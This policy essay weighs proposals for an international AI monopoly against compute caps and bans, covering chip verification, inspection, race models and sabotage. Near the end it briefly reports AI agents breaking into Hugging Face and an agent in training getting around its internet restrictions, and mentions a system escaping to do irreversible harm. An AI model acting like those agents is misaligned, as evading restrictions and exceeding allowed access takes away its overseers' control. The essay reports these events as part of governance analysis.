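In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to train advanced models above a certain amount of compute. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, a prohibition that a joint laboratory lacks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work.

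Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as for the ban in MIRI's later draft agreement. The two proposals would forbid much the same training runs, except that MAGIC allows them inside its own facility. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and they suggest a second, lower threshold above which national authorities would closely monitor and audit training runs but not prohibit them.

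Member states would require cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above the limit, and would check that other members did the same. To make the moratorium last, they would also track chips and use export controls against countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that enforcing the limit at home would require no new monitoring, because cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. This seems too optimistic, because a company or an army that trains models in its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider.

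Inside the facility, researchers would start from models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff would undergo strict background checks and promise not to work on similar projects after they left. The site would be in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would allow more varied research but make secrets harder to keep.

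Under the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the United States and China might champion the project with an initial group of supporters, and every other country could join. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, which MAGIC could share with all its members at almost no extra cost. Larger economic gains might come later from general-purpose systems. Not every member would have access to the most advanced research, because wide access would increase the risk of leaks and misuse. The proposal doesn't cover whether governments would accept the moratorium on advanced AI development outside MAGIC, or what laws they would need to enforce it.

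### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a project that requires less agreement. It would build AGI, which he defines more strictly than most people do, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than humans can. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Intelsat began with interim agreements, and MacAskill's treaty would also be interim. Its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

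The founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the countries essential to making advanced chips, except Taiwan. Others could join later, including China, the EU and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei). Members would contribute money, goods or services, and the project would hire one or more companies to build the AI systems. The United States would hold just over half of the shares and votes.

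Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. This resembles the balance of plants in the 1946 plan, but only among friendly countries. If China stayed out, it would host none of the capacity and couldn't rely on the balance to protect it.

Countries that did not join could still share some of the benefits if they remained in good standing, but would lose all AI-related trade if they did not. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, either by law or in practice, and thinks the monopoly is one of the two main sources of the project's value. The other is that partners could make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

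He prefers this design to a UN-led project because he thinks it would be more feasible and would require fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. He accepts that it would be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. His support is tentative, and he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

| Design | What it pools | Who can join | What it forbids outside |
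|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Uranium, thorium, dangerous plants and weapons research | All nations, through the UN | The same activities by anyone else |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI research and the compute for it | Any country | Training above a compute threshold |
| MacAskill's project | Money, goods, services and computing capacity | US-led founders, then other countries | Rival AGI projects, by law or in practice |
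| Joint laboratory modelled on CERN | Researchers and expensive equipment | Countries that share the cost | Nothing |

### Three borderline cases

Suppose the United States and its allies merge their frontier projects and leave China out. The merged project would be international, because several governments would supervise it, but it would not have exclusive control while Chinese companies kept developing their own systems. The merger would remove some competition among the allies but leave the most important rivalry, with China, in place. Similarly, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a separate satellite organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

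China might also doubt that the project was really international. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay reviewing Waqar Zaidi's history of plans to internationalise aviation and atomic energy, notes that many early proposals for a global security force relied on particular countries' armed forces, often the proposer's own, under an international flag. If the American-led project got so far ahead that China gave up, it would have exclusive control but not China's agreement, and to Beijing this would look like hegemony even if several countries took part. The project would become an international monopoly if China accepted a place in it, which probably depends on whether the terms gave China any real influence.

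A joint project between the United States and China could come much closer to a monopoly, because it would include both of the leading powers. How close would depend mostly on what they shut down. If both kept their own frontier laboratories and also ran a shared one, they would have a CERN for AI rather than a monopoly. If they closed their civilian laboratories but exempted military ones, the race would probably continue in secret. The joint project would have something like a monopoly only if the agreement covered all of their frontier work.

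Even then, the other countries would not have agreed to anything. The United States and China could use their control over chips to stop them from building rival systems, but those countries would see the arrangement as a hegemony of two. MAGIC's open membership is one answer to this, because more governments could claim a say, although the two founders would still control most of what the project needed.

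Finally, one company might win the market and gain exclusive control without any treaty. This would also be hegemony, because no international body would govern the company. Regulation by its home government would not change that, and could make other countries worse off by giving one state a say over a technology they all depended on. The company's control would become an international monopoly only if an international body took charge of its frontier development and other states accepted the arrangement.

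The winner would have little reason to hand over its monopoly. The consultants of 1946 could tell Americans that sharing the bomb meant giving up an advantage they would lose anyway, because the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb little more than three years later. A company that has beaten all its competitors, or a government that controls such a company, may expect its lead to last much longer. The consultants' argument would then be weakest when one developer was closest to having a monopoly to hand over.

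## Whether a monopoly would need less inspection

An international monopoly would do the most advanced AI work itself, so governments would not have to judge each other's training runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it would therefore need less invasive monitoring than a cap on development. They make the case in a few sentences. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agreement lets several countries develop AI on a large scale, inspectors have to judge how each country uses its computers.
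2. If only one body may do this work, anyone else who holds the necessary inputs has already broken the agreement.
3. Outsiders can observe what a state possesses more easily than how the state uses it.
4. The monopoly does not itself require any check that is equally intrusive.
5. A monopoly therefore needs less inspection than a cap.

The argument that a monopoly would need less inspection comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. It is convincing for uranium, which had only limited commercial uses in 1946. It is harder to apply to AI chips, mainly because they have many commercial uses.

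### How closely a cap makes inspectors look

A cap leaves the computers with companies and states, and the same data centre can do permitted work one week and forbidden work the next. Satellite images can't show which it is doing. Harack and colleagues think that even espionage and cyberattacks are unlikely to give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of what runs in a rival's data centres. Checking compliance therefore requires inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres.

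How much inspectors need to see depends on the kind of cap. If the agreement limits how many chips a country may own, inspectors only have to count chips. If it limits the size of training runs, they have to measure the computing power each run uses, but they don't need to know what the model is for. If it allows some large models and forbids others, they have to examine the work itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a monopoly with this last, most demanding kind of cap, under which inspectors must find out whether a state is developing "a sanctioned or unsanctioned system". They also point out that violations are easier to catch if a rule bans all computing above a certain scale than if it separates acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. A monopoly can have this simpler kind of rule because it bans large-scale work for everyone else, but a cap can have one too.

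### When owning the equipment is enough

The second premise is the consultants' "red light" of 1946, which applied to plutonium reactors as well as uranium mines. Under their report (text on Atomic Archive), a government would break the agreement by starting to build such a reactor, whatever its stated purpose.

This doesn't carry over easily to chips, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones for their customers. Nobody could confiscate all of them without shutting down services people depend on. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about NPT+, that a regime restricting access to chips will be difficult or impossible to build if national economies rely on chips good enough for advanced AI. A monopoly would face the same problem, since it would have to restrict access in the leading countries as well.

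Even under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have had to check how nations used the equipment left to them. According to Atomic Archive, it would have visited licensed power reactors frequently and research reactors less often. The visitors would have been engineers who also gave the operators technical advice, so the visits would have had some value for the host country. The consultants could keep inspection light because they expected physical barriers to prevent much of the misuse. The fuel was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs, and the reactors would have had no opening for inserting fresh uranium or thorium.

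For chips, the closest equivalent to such a barrier is a slow network connection between small groups of them, which makes large models hard to train. But governments could impose the same restriction under a cap, so it is not an advantage of the monopoly.

The monopoly could instead run all large-scale AI services itself and sell access through an API. No one else would then need a large cluster, and owning one would be a clear violation. But hospitals, banks and armies would have to send their data to the international body's computers. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would probably be just as unwilling to send military queries to a foreign data centre.

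### Chips that nobody declares

Possession of chips is easier to observe than their use, in the sense that an inspector inside a data centre can count the chips without reading any code. But the inspector has to know where the data centre is. A state can cheat by hiding it, and then outsiders can see neither the chips nor how they are being used.

The consultants didn't expect this to be a serious problem for atomic energy. A secret bomb programme would have needed many large, distinctive plants to get from the mine to the weapon, and they thought nobody could hide such an effort. A state that hides AI chips starts with the finished product and needs a building, electricity and cooling, so its task is more like hiding plutonium that already exists.

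Any agreement must therefore deal with the chips that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that these chips will matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It also expects voluntary declarations to fail, because the United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

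Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that both a cap and a monopoly created by treaty might require chip tracking. They think a cap may need more surveillance, because it would come with less control over the chip supply chain. But governments could put chip factories under international supervision and still let several countries develop AI. If control of the factories reduces the need for surveillance, governments can have that benefit without a monopoly.

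A monopoly would also create new opportunities to steal chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways a state could secretly obtain chips. For example, a factory could underreport its production, or someone could take chips from a data centre, a shipment or a site where they are waiting for destruction. Most chips could stay where they are under a cap, but a monopoly that collected or destroyed the world's large clusters would have to move millions of chips, and inspectors would have to watch the shipments and warehouses.

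A hidden data centre can be illegal without a monopoly. MIRI's draft agreement allows groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities, so an undeclared data centre above that size breaks the agreement whatever it is computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest another rule that could work with any of the routes. The ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's satellites and sensors, and a similar clause could require states to keep large data centres visible. The only further step a monopoly takes is to make declared clusters illegal too.

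### A state with a million chips

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 advanced chips, each about as powerful as an H100, and secretly moves 10,000 of them to a new site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, the state's whole stock draws about 1,000 megawatts.

Under a cap, the state declares the other 990,000 chips and keeps using them to train and run models within the limits. Under a strict monopoly, which removes all large clusters, it hands over those 990,000 chips and claims it had no more. Under a looser monopoly, it hands over 490,000 and keeps 500,000 for commercial services, which may run models but not train large ones.

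| What inspectors must establish | Cap | Strict monopoly | Looser monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the state had more chips than it admits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a hidden 10-megawatt site exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of declared chips whose use they must check | 990,000 | None | 500,000 |
| What they look for in those chips | Training that breaks the cap | Nothing | Any large training run |
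| Whether the monopoly itself follows its rules | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

The missing chips are equally hard to notice in all three cases. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, around 5 per cent of the world's total, to remain unaccounted for. If inspectors' count of this state's chips had the same margin of error, it could be off by 50,000, which is five times the number the state has hidden, so a handover of 990,000 would look complete.

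They could still look for the site itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit every known one in a single country. But a violator could disguise its site, for example as a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site could pass for a fairly small one.

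If inspectors got inside a site, they would recognise a violation quickly under any of the three agreements. A large cluster of AI chips there would itself be a violation under the strict monopoly, while under the other two agreements the inspectors would also have to check whether the site was on the register.

Hidden sites become harder to find as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips three years newer, a hidden site could do the same work on about 2.4 megawatts. But the violator would first have to get those chips past the inspectors who track production.

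The agreements differ much more in how they deal with declared chips. Under the cap or the looser monopoly, the state doesn't need a hidden site, because it can assign 10,000 chips in a large declared data centre to a forbidden training run. Inspectors who counted the chips would find them all present. Those 10,000 are about 1 per cent of the declared chips under the cap and 2 per cent under the looser monopoly, so to rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 99 and 98 per cent of the chips' working time respectively.

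The strict monopoly prevents a state from hiding a training run in a large declared data centre, because the state no longer has one. Inspectors therefore have no reason to ask what the state's computers are doing, and this is where a monopoly could reduce inspection the most.

The looser monopoly reduces the need for inspection less. Inspectors only have to tell training apart from running finished models, which should be easier than telling permitted training from forbidden training. But they still need access to half a million chips or to equipment that monitors them, and the state's commercial and military secrets may be in the same buildings.

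Even the strict monopoly has to define what counts as a large cluster. If the limit is 16 chips, the state could spread 10,000 chips across 625 legal groups, each drawing only about 16 kilowatts. Inspectors would then have to find out whether someone had linked the groups to train a single model, so they would again be checking how the chips are used. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a footnote that simple limits on computing power work only if developers can't get around them by running more slowly or spreading the work across several systems.

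### A ban without a monopoly

Governments could set an equally clear rule by banning large training runs everywhere, with no exemption for an international body. MIRI's draft proposes such a ban. It leaves large data centres in private hands, and inspection would start, as under the looser monopoly, with checking whether their chips are training new models or running existing ones.

If the state in the example kept its 990,000 declared chips under such a ban, inspectors would look for the same thing as under the looser monopoly, but would have to check more chips. If governments also removed the chips, inspectors would have no more to check than under the strict monopoly. In both cases, they would not have to supervise an international developer. A monopoly would therefore require more inspection than a ban that removes the same chips.

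A monopoly has other advantages over a ban. It would let frontier development continue, which could make the agreement more attractive to governments that want the benefits of that development. The monopoly's staff would also know the latest methods, whereas inspectors under a ban could fall behind, as the consultants of 1946 feared, especially if the ban covered research.

Researchers might also need less supervision than under MIRI's draft. An international body could employ many of them, so fewer would be working elsewhere with the knowledge to start a covert project. But the body's employees would know its most valuable secrets, and it would have to make sure they didn't take those secrets home.

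### Inspecting the monopoly itself

Countries that gave up their own frontier development would want to know that the international body trained only the agreed models, that no member was copying those models and that the host country was not interfering. To check, they would need access to code, models and staff. This is at least as intrusive as anything inspectors would do under a cap, so the fourth premise is false if it refers only to how intrusive inspection has to be.

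The claim that a monopoly would need less inspection is more plausible if it is about whose secrets are at risk. An international data centre would not contain a national army's secrets unless armed forces used its services. Members could also send their own people to work there instead of relying on occasional visits. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They note that shared institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. One of their examples is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which Western European countries shared control of two industries central to their security.

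This evidence supports only part of the case for a monopoly. Members of a joint project can see what happens inside it, but they can't tell from this whether one of them is secretly running another. A monopoly only exists if there are no such projects, so its members would need to search for hidden chips as well as supervise the joint project.

The body could make supervision easier from the start. According to Atomic Archive, the consultants expected the Authority to choose its methods and plan its plants with auditing in mind, and to leave some uranium deposits alone if it couldn't audit them adequately. An AI body could build monitoring equipment into its data centres and avoid training methods that its members found hard to check. This would be easier than adding the equipment to hundreds of data centres that companies designed for other purposes.

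Supervision would still be risky, because inspectors and visiting staff might learn how to build the most advanced systems. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could use that knowledge to catch up. If its agents stole a finished model, it could run the model without doing any training. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe with inspection would therefore also arise inside the monopoly, because the access that reassures honest members would also help a member preparing to break the agreement.

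### If modest AI is dangerous

A monopoly on the most advanced systems does little to control less advanced ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in another footnote that if even modest AI can help rogue actors develop powerful biological weapons, staying at the cutting edge won't be enough, and some form of global verification will be necessary. They write that this "is likely to be the case".

Inspectors would then have to search for much smaller sites. A cluster of 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above that size worldwide. Millions of ordinary businesses in the United States also use about that much electricity. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover these processors too, or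 limit what they can do.

If someone could cause a disaster with an existing model, inspectors would also have to check what people asked models to do, which MIRI's team considers harder to verify than training. A monopoly might lead companies to release fewer dangerous models, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. For this kind of misuse, governments would need much the same checks whether they had a monopoly, a cap or a ban.

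### How much of the argument survives

A monopoly would need less intrusive inspection of states than a cap that lets several countries train large models, but only if three conditions hold. First, there must be no large clusters outside the monopoly, unless physical restrictions prevent them from training large models. Second, inspectors must be able to find existing chips and track new ones well enough that no state can hide a dangerous number. Third, the danger must come mainly from large-scale development, not from small models or models already in circulation.

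If commercial clusters that could be used for training remain under a monopoly, inspectors still have to monitor their use, but they no longer have to separate permitted from forbidden training. A monopoly also doesn't help inspectors find hidden chips, which may be their hardest task. If they can't find them, a monopoly fails for the same reason as a cap.

The remaining advantage could still matter in negotiations, because great powers have been more willing to let rivals count their missiles than examine their secret work. A strict monopoly would require more counting and less examination, but governments would have to give up the computers altogether, and some might prefer to accept inspectors.

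Emery-Xu and colleagues have another reason to expect light inspection. If a monopoly's lead did persuade rivals to stop competing, a few thousand hidden chips would matter much less.

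## Whether a single developer would stay ahead and take fewer risks

Whether rivals would stop competing with a monopoly depends partly on its head start, the time by which it leads the next developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international body could deter newcomers through "an unassailable technological lead" instead of coercion. A developer that far ahead could also be careful, because it could spend a few months on safety and still be first.

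### Why a lead might grow

A developer pays for training before anyone uses the system. Suppose training costs $100 million and each use costs another 2 cents. With 10 billion uses, the developer spends a total of 3 cents per use. A rival with only 1 billion uses spends 12 cents, so it has to charge more or lose money until it grows. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such economies of scale partly explain why American and Chinese companies are ahead of European and South-East Asian ones.

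A lead can also reinforce itself, because the extra customers it attracts pay for more chips and specialised data. A company that sells popular office software can build its own model into it and leave other models out. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such a lead could lengthen breakout time and discourage newcomers even where monitoring was poor.

These advantages work best against rivals that need to make a profit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies get much of their money from investors. A company can therefore keep competing at a loss as long as investors expect it to catch up. A government may fund development without expecting any profit, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb.

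### How long leads last now

Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a Capabilities Index and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in first place.

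The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but that count includes changes between models from the same company. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini, and the company led for 194 days in all. Some of the changes were also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Still, the leading companies were very close. In Epoch AI's June data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on an index where each score is uncertain by several points.

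Followers are only months behind the leading developers. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private.

| Comparison | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same models on a stricter test | 6 months |
| Open models behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
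| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months |

Epoch AI gets the four-month figure by treating an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. The gap rises to six months if the open model has to score higher. Epoch AI thinks its method probably understates the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. The figure for cyber capabilities comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

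The gap between countries has varied more, from four to 14 months. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the United States has stayed ahead even though the lead has repeatedly passed from one American company to another.

These figures come from a market in which several rich companies compete, so they don't show how far ahead a coalition could get if it pooled most of the world's chips and stopped publishing its methods. But they suggest that the market won't produce a monopoly by itself soon. A state that refused to join an international monopoly would also have a good starting point, since it could download models that were at the frontier only months earlier.

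### If AI does the research

Leads could become much larger if AI systems take over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but can't yet design its own successor without people. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that automated research could improve AI fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear, because adding computing power and AI agents also adds repetition and waste.

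Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 per cent. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling roughly every year. The effect of better algorithms on AI is about 6.5 in the units they use. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

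They think the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

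The calculation is rough, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Faster progress would widen the gap between two developers even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. If the follower is six months behind, the gap is 7.5 points when both improve by 15 points a year and 30 points when both improve by 60 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then become large differences in power.

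The biggest developer might benefit most from better algorithms. According to some estimates, they have made training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over three years, that is about a 16-fold gain for a frontier project and a 3.4-fold gain for a small one. If this continued, a covert project with stolen methods but few chips would fall further behind. But researchers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they had large clusters, and a state with few chips would look for different methods.

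Acceleration could also be limited to work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. A monopoly might then be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in tasks that depend on messy information from the outside world.

### Why a rival might keep going

Even a very large lead will not deter a rival that sees value in coming second. The Soviet Union was second to build nuclear weapons and still gained a great deal, because its arsenal could deter an attack. A state that expects the second-best AI to protect it in the same way has good reason to keep building.

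If the winner would gain complete control, coming second would be worth much less. But a state that believed this would also have the strongest reason to stop the leader before it finished, so the lead most likely to discourage a rival from competing is also the most likely to provoke an attack.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a formal basis for the claim that developers without rivals are more careful. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a precaution level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

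A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, every team chooses

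*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or full precautions if this comes to more than 1. At this level, the better chance of winning that a team would get from taking slightly fewer precautions is exactly offset by the greater danger if it wins. Precautions fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. They increase with μ, because when teams differ more in skill, a small shortcut is less likely to decide the race.

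If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a precaution level of *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's skill is public, only the skill gap between the top two teams matters. The leader can choose a precaution level equal to that gap divided by *e*, up to 1. If it took more precautions, the second team would rather take fewer and overtake it than lose.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated by averaging these formulas over all the teams' possible skill levels.

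| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. A lone team takes every precaution, as advocates of a monopoly would hope. Reducing the number of teams without getting down to one helps much less. If three bitter rivals who know each other's skills become two, the risk falls from 75 per cent to 67. If all three keep competing but their enmity is halved, it falls to 53 per cent. Merging American and allied laboratories might therefore make the race less safe than keeping them separate but letting China share in the benefits. This comparison leaves out the possibility that the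 merged team would be further ahead, which would reduce the risk.

The lone team is safe partly because the model assumes that precautions only slow it down and that it knows how to make its system completely safe by taking enough of them. A real monopoly might not know how, and it might also hurry for reasons other than competition, as the Uber engineers did when they wanted to impress their new chief executive. An international body would be under pressure to impress many governments, all of which had given up their own frontier projects in return for results.

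### What inspectors might reveal

*Racing to the precipice* presents as surprising its finding that information makes the race more dangerous. In the table, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows anyone's skill. This seems to be a reason against inspection, since inspectors who visit a rival's data centres may learn how advanced that rival is.

But the risk differs greatly between close races and uneven ones. With two teams, full enmity and public skills, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent if the leader is ahead by 0.1 in skill and 20 per cent if it is ahead by 0.8. If neither team knew any skill levels, including its own, the chance would be 50 per cent in both cases. Publishing the skills therefore makes the race safer whenever the gap is more than 0.5. The average risk still rises, because only a quarter of randomly chosen pairs are that far apart.

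*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later model that Emery-Xu helped develop, compares the same three situations. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals that learn they are far apart can relax, while rivals that learn they are close cut more corners on safety.

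An inspector doesn't have to reveal how capable a rival's AI systems are, though. These theoretical models deal with what teams know about each other's skill, whereas an arms-control inspector mainly checks what the other side is doing. If the United States learns that China has no forbidden training run under way, it has less reason to hurry, even if it learns nothing about the quality of Chinese AI. The results therefore favour checks that give a simple answer about compliance, like the sensor in the INF Treaty, over visits that let inspectors look around.

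Governments can already test each other's public models and read Epoch AI's index, so inspectors would mostly add information about systems that companies or armies hadn't released. That information could reassure a monopoly. If it knew that the only covert project had 10,000 old chips, it could keep working slowly, whereas rumours of a project of unknown size might lead it to race against a rival that was far behind or didn't exist.

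### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic's policies fit the model well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company has less reason to pause if it expects a rival to overtake it in the meantime, and Anthropic openly accepted this in the new policy.

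Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later that year. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

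Competition doesn't force companies to ignore every danger. But these pauses probably set the companies back much less than the one Anthropic had once promised would have. Two weeks is less than a third of the time a typical leading model has stayed at the top, and both companies kept much of their other work going. They were also responding to things their own systems had just done. Stopping for a year because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet would be much harder to justify to investors, and a large lead would matter most for that kind of pause.

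No one can know how long either company would have paused without rivals. A monopoly might have paused for longer, but it might also have been under less pressure to tell anyone what had gone wrong.

### Racing for the lead

The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the idea that the United States and its allies should win the race to AGI and then set the terms for everyone else. He argues that a coalition hoping to be careful once it is far ahead must first get that far ahead. He thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so winning the race would be as disastrous as losing it. He wants governments to require developers to prove quantitatively that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers must, and to build only systems that people can control.

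The danger of racing for a lead could easily outweigh the benefit of having one. If racing carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year and a coalition needed four years to establish a secure lead over its rivals, the total risk before its monopoly began would be almost 19 per cent. If the rivals sped up in response, the risk would be higher and the coalition might never establish that lead.

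Tegmark's objection is much weaker against a monopoly created by treaty, because the members would close their own frontier projects at the start instead of racing each other. It is strongest against a coalition without China. Supporters of such a coalition can reply that the race is happening anyway and that pooling the allied projects would at least reduce the number of competitors. That reply works only if the coalition uses its extra resources to slow down, but it would be formed to get further ahead.

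### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up with the leading developer may still be able to slow it down through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one country control over the others. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and hope it would deter states from trying to dominate, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack.

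If they are right, a coalition's lead would become less secure as it grew. The coalition would probably respond by hiding its data centres, protecting them heavily and telling outsiders as little as possible. That would make it harder for its own members to check what it was doing. The coalition might also rush to finish before it was attacked, so a developer without a close competitor could still have a strong reason to cut corners.

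The threat might not always work. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that both sides would lose. A rival might not recognise a decisive advance in time, and destroying the computers wouldn't help if someone had already copied the model elsewhere. But even the possibility of an attack could lead a government to start hiding its data centres.

China would have much less reason for sabotage if it belonged to an international monopoly and had a real share in the benefits and decisions. This is an important advantage over a coalition that simply gets ahead.

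### When one developer is wrong

A single developer also has only one set of methods. If its researchers misunderstand how their system works, no competing laboratory has built a different system that might expose the mistake. Competitors have a commercial reason to look for each other's faults, and customers can switch if a competitor finds any.

But having more developers also creates more chances for something to go badly wrong. If each of four developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 8 per cent. A single, equally careful developer would have a 2 per cent chance. To make four developers as safe as one, their checks on each other would have to cut each one's risk by about three-quarters, to 0.5 per cent.

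Outside checks are most valuable for problems that develop slowly, such as a model that gives subtly bad advice to millions of people, because other laboratories would have time to notice and offer something better. These checks would be of little use against a system that did irreversible harm within hours of escaping. Having fewer developers is probably safer for that kind of danger.

A monopoly could get some of the benefits of competition by setting up separate teams with different methods, which Hausenloy and colleagues' network of laboratories would allow. The monopoly could also pay outsiders to look for faults and give them access to its models. But the teams would share an employer, and if its leaders went ahead despite one team's objections, that team couldn't take its work to a competitor.

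## Who would control the monopoly

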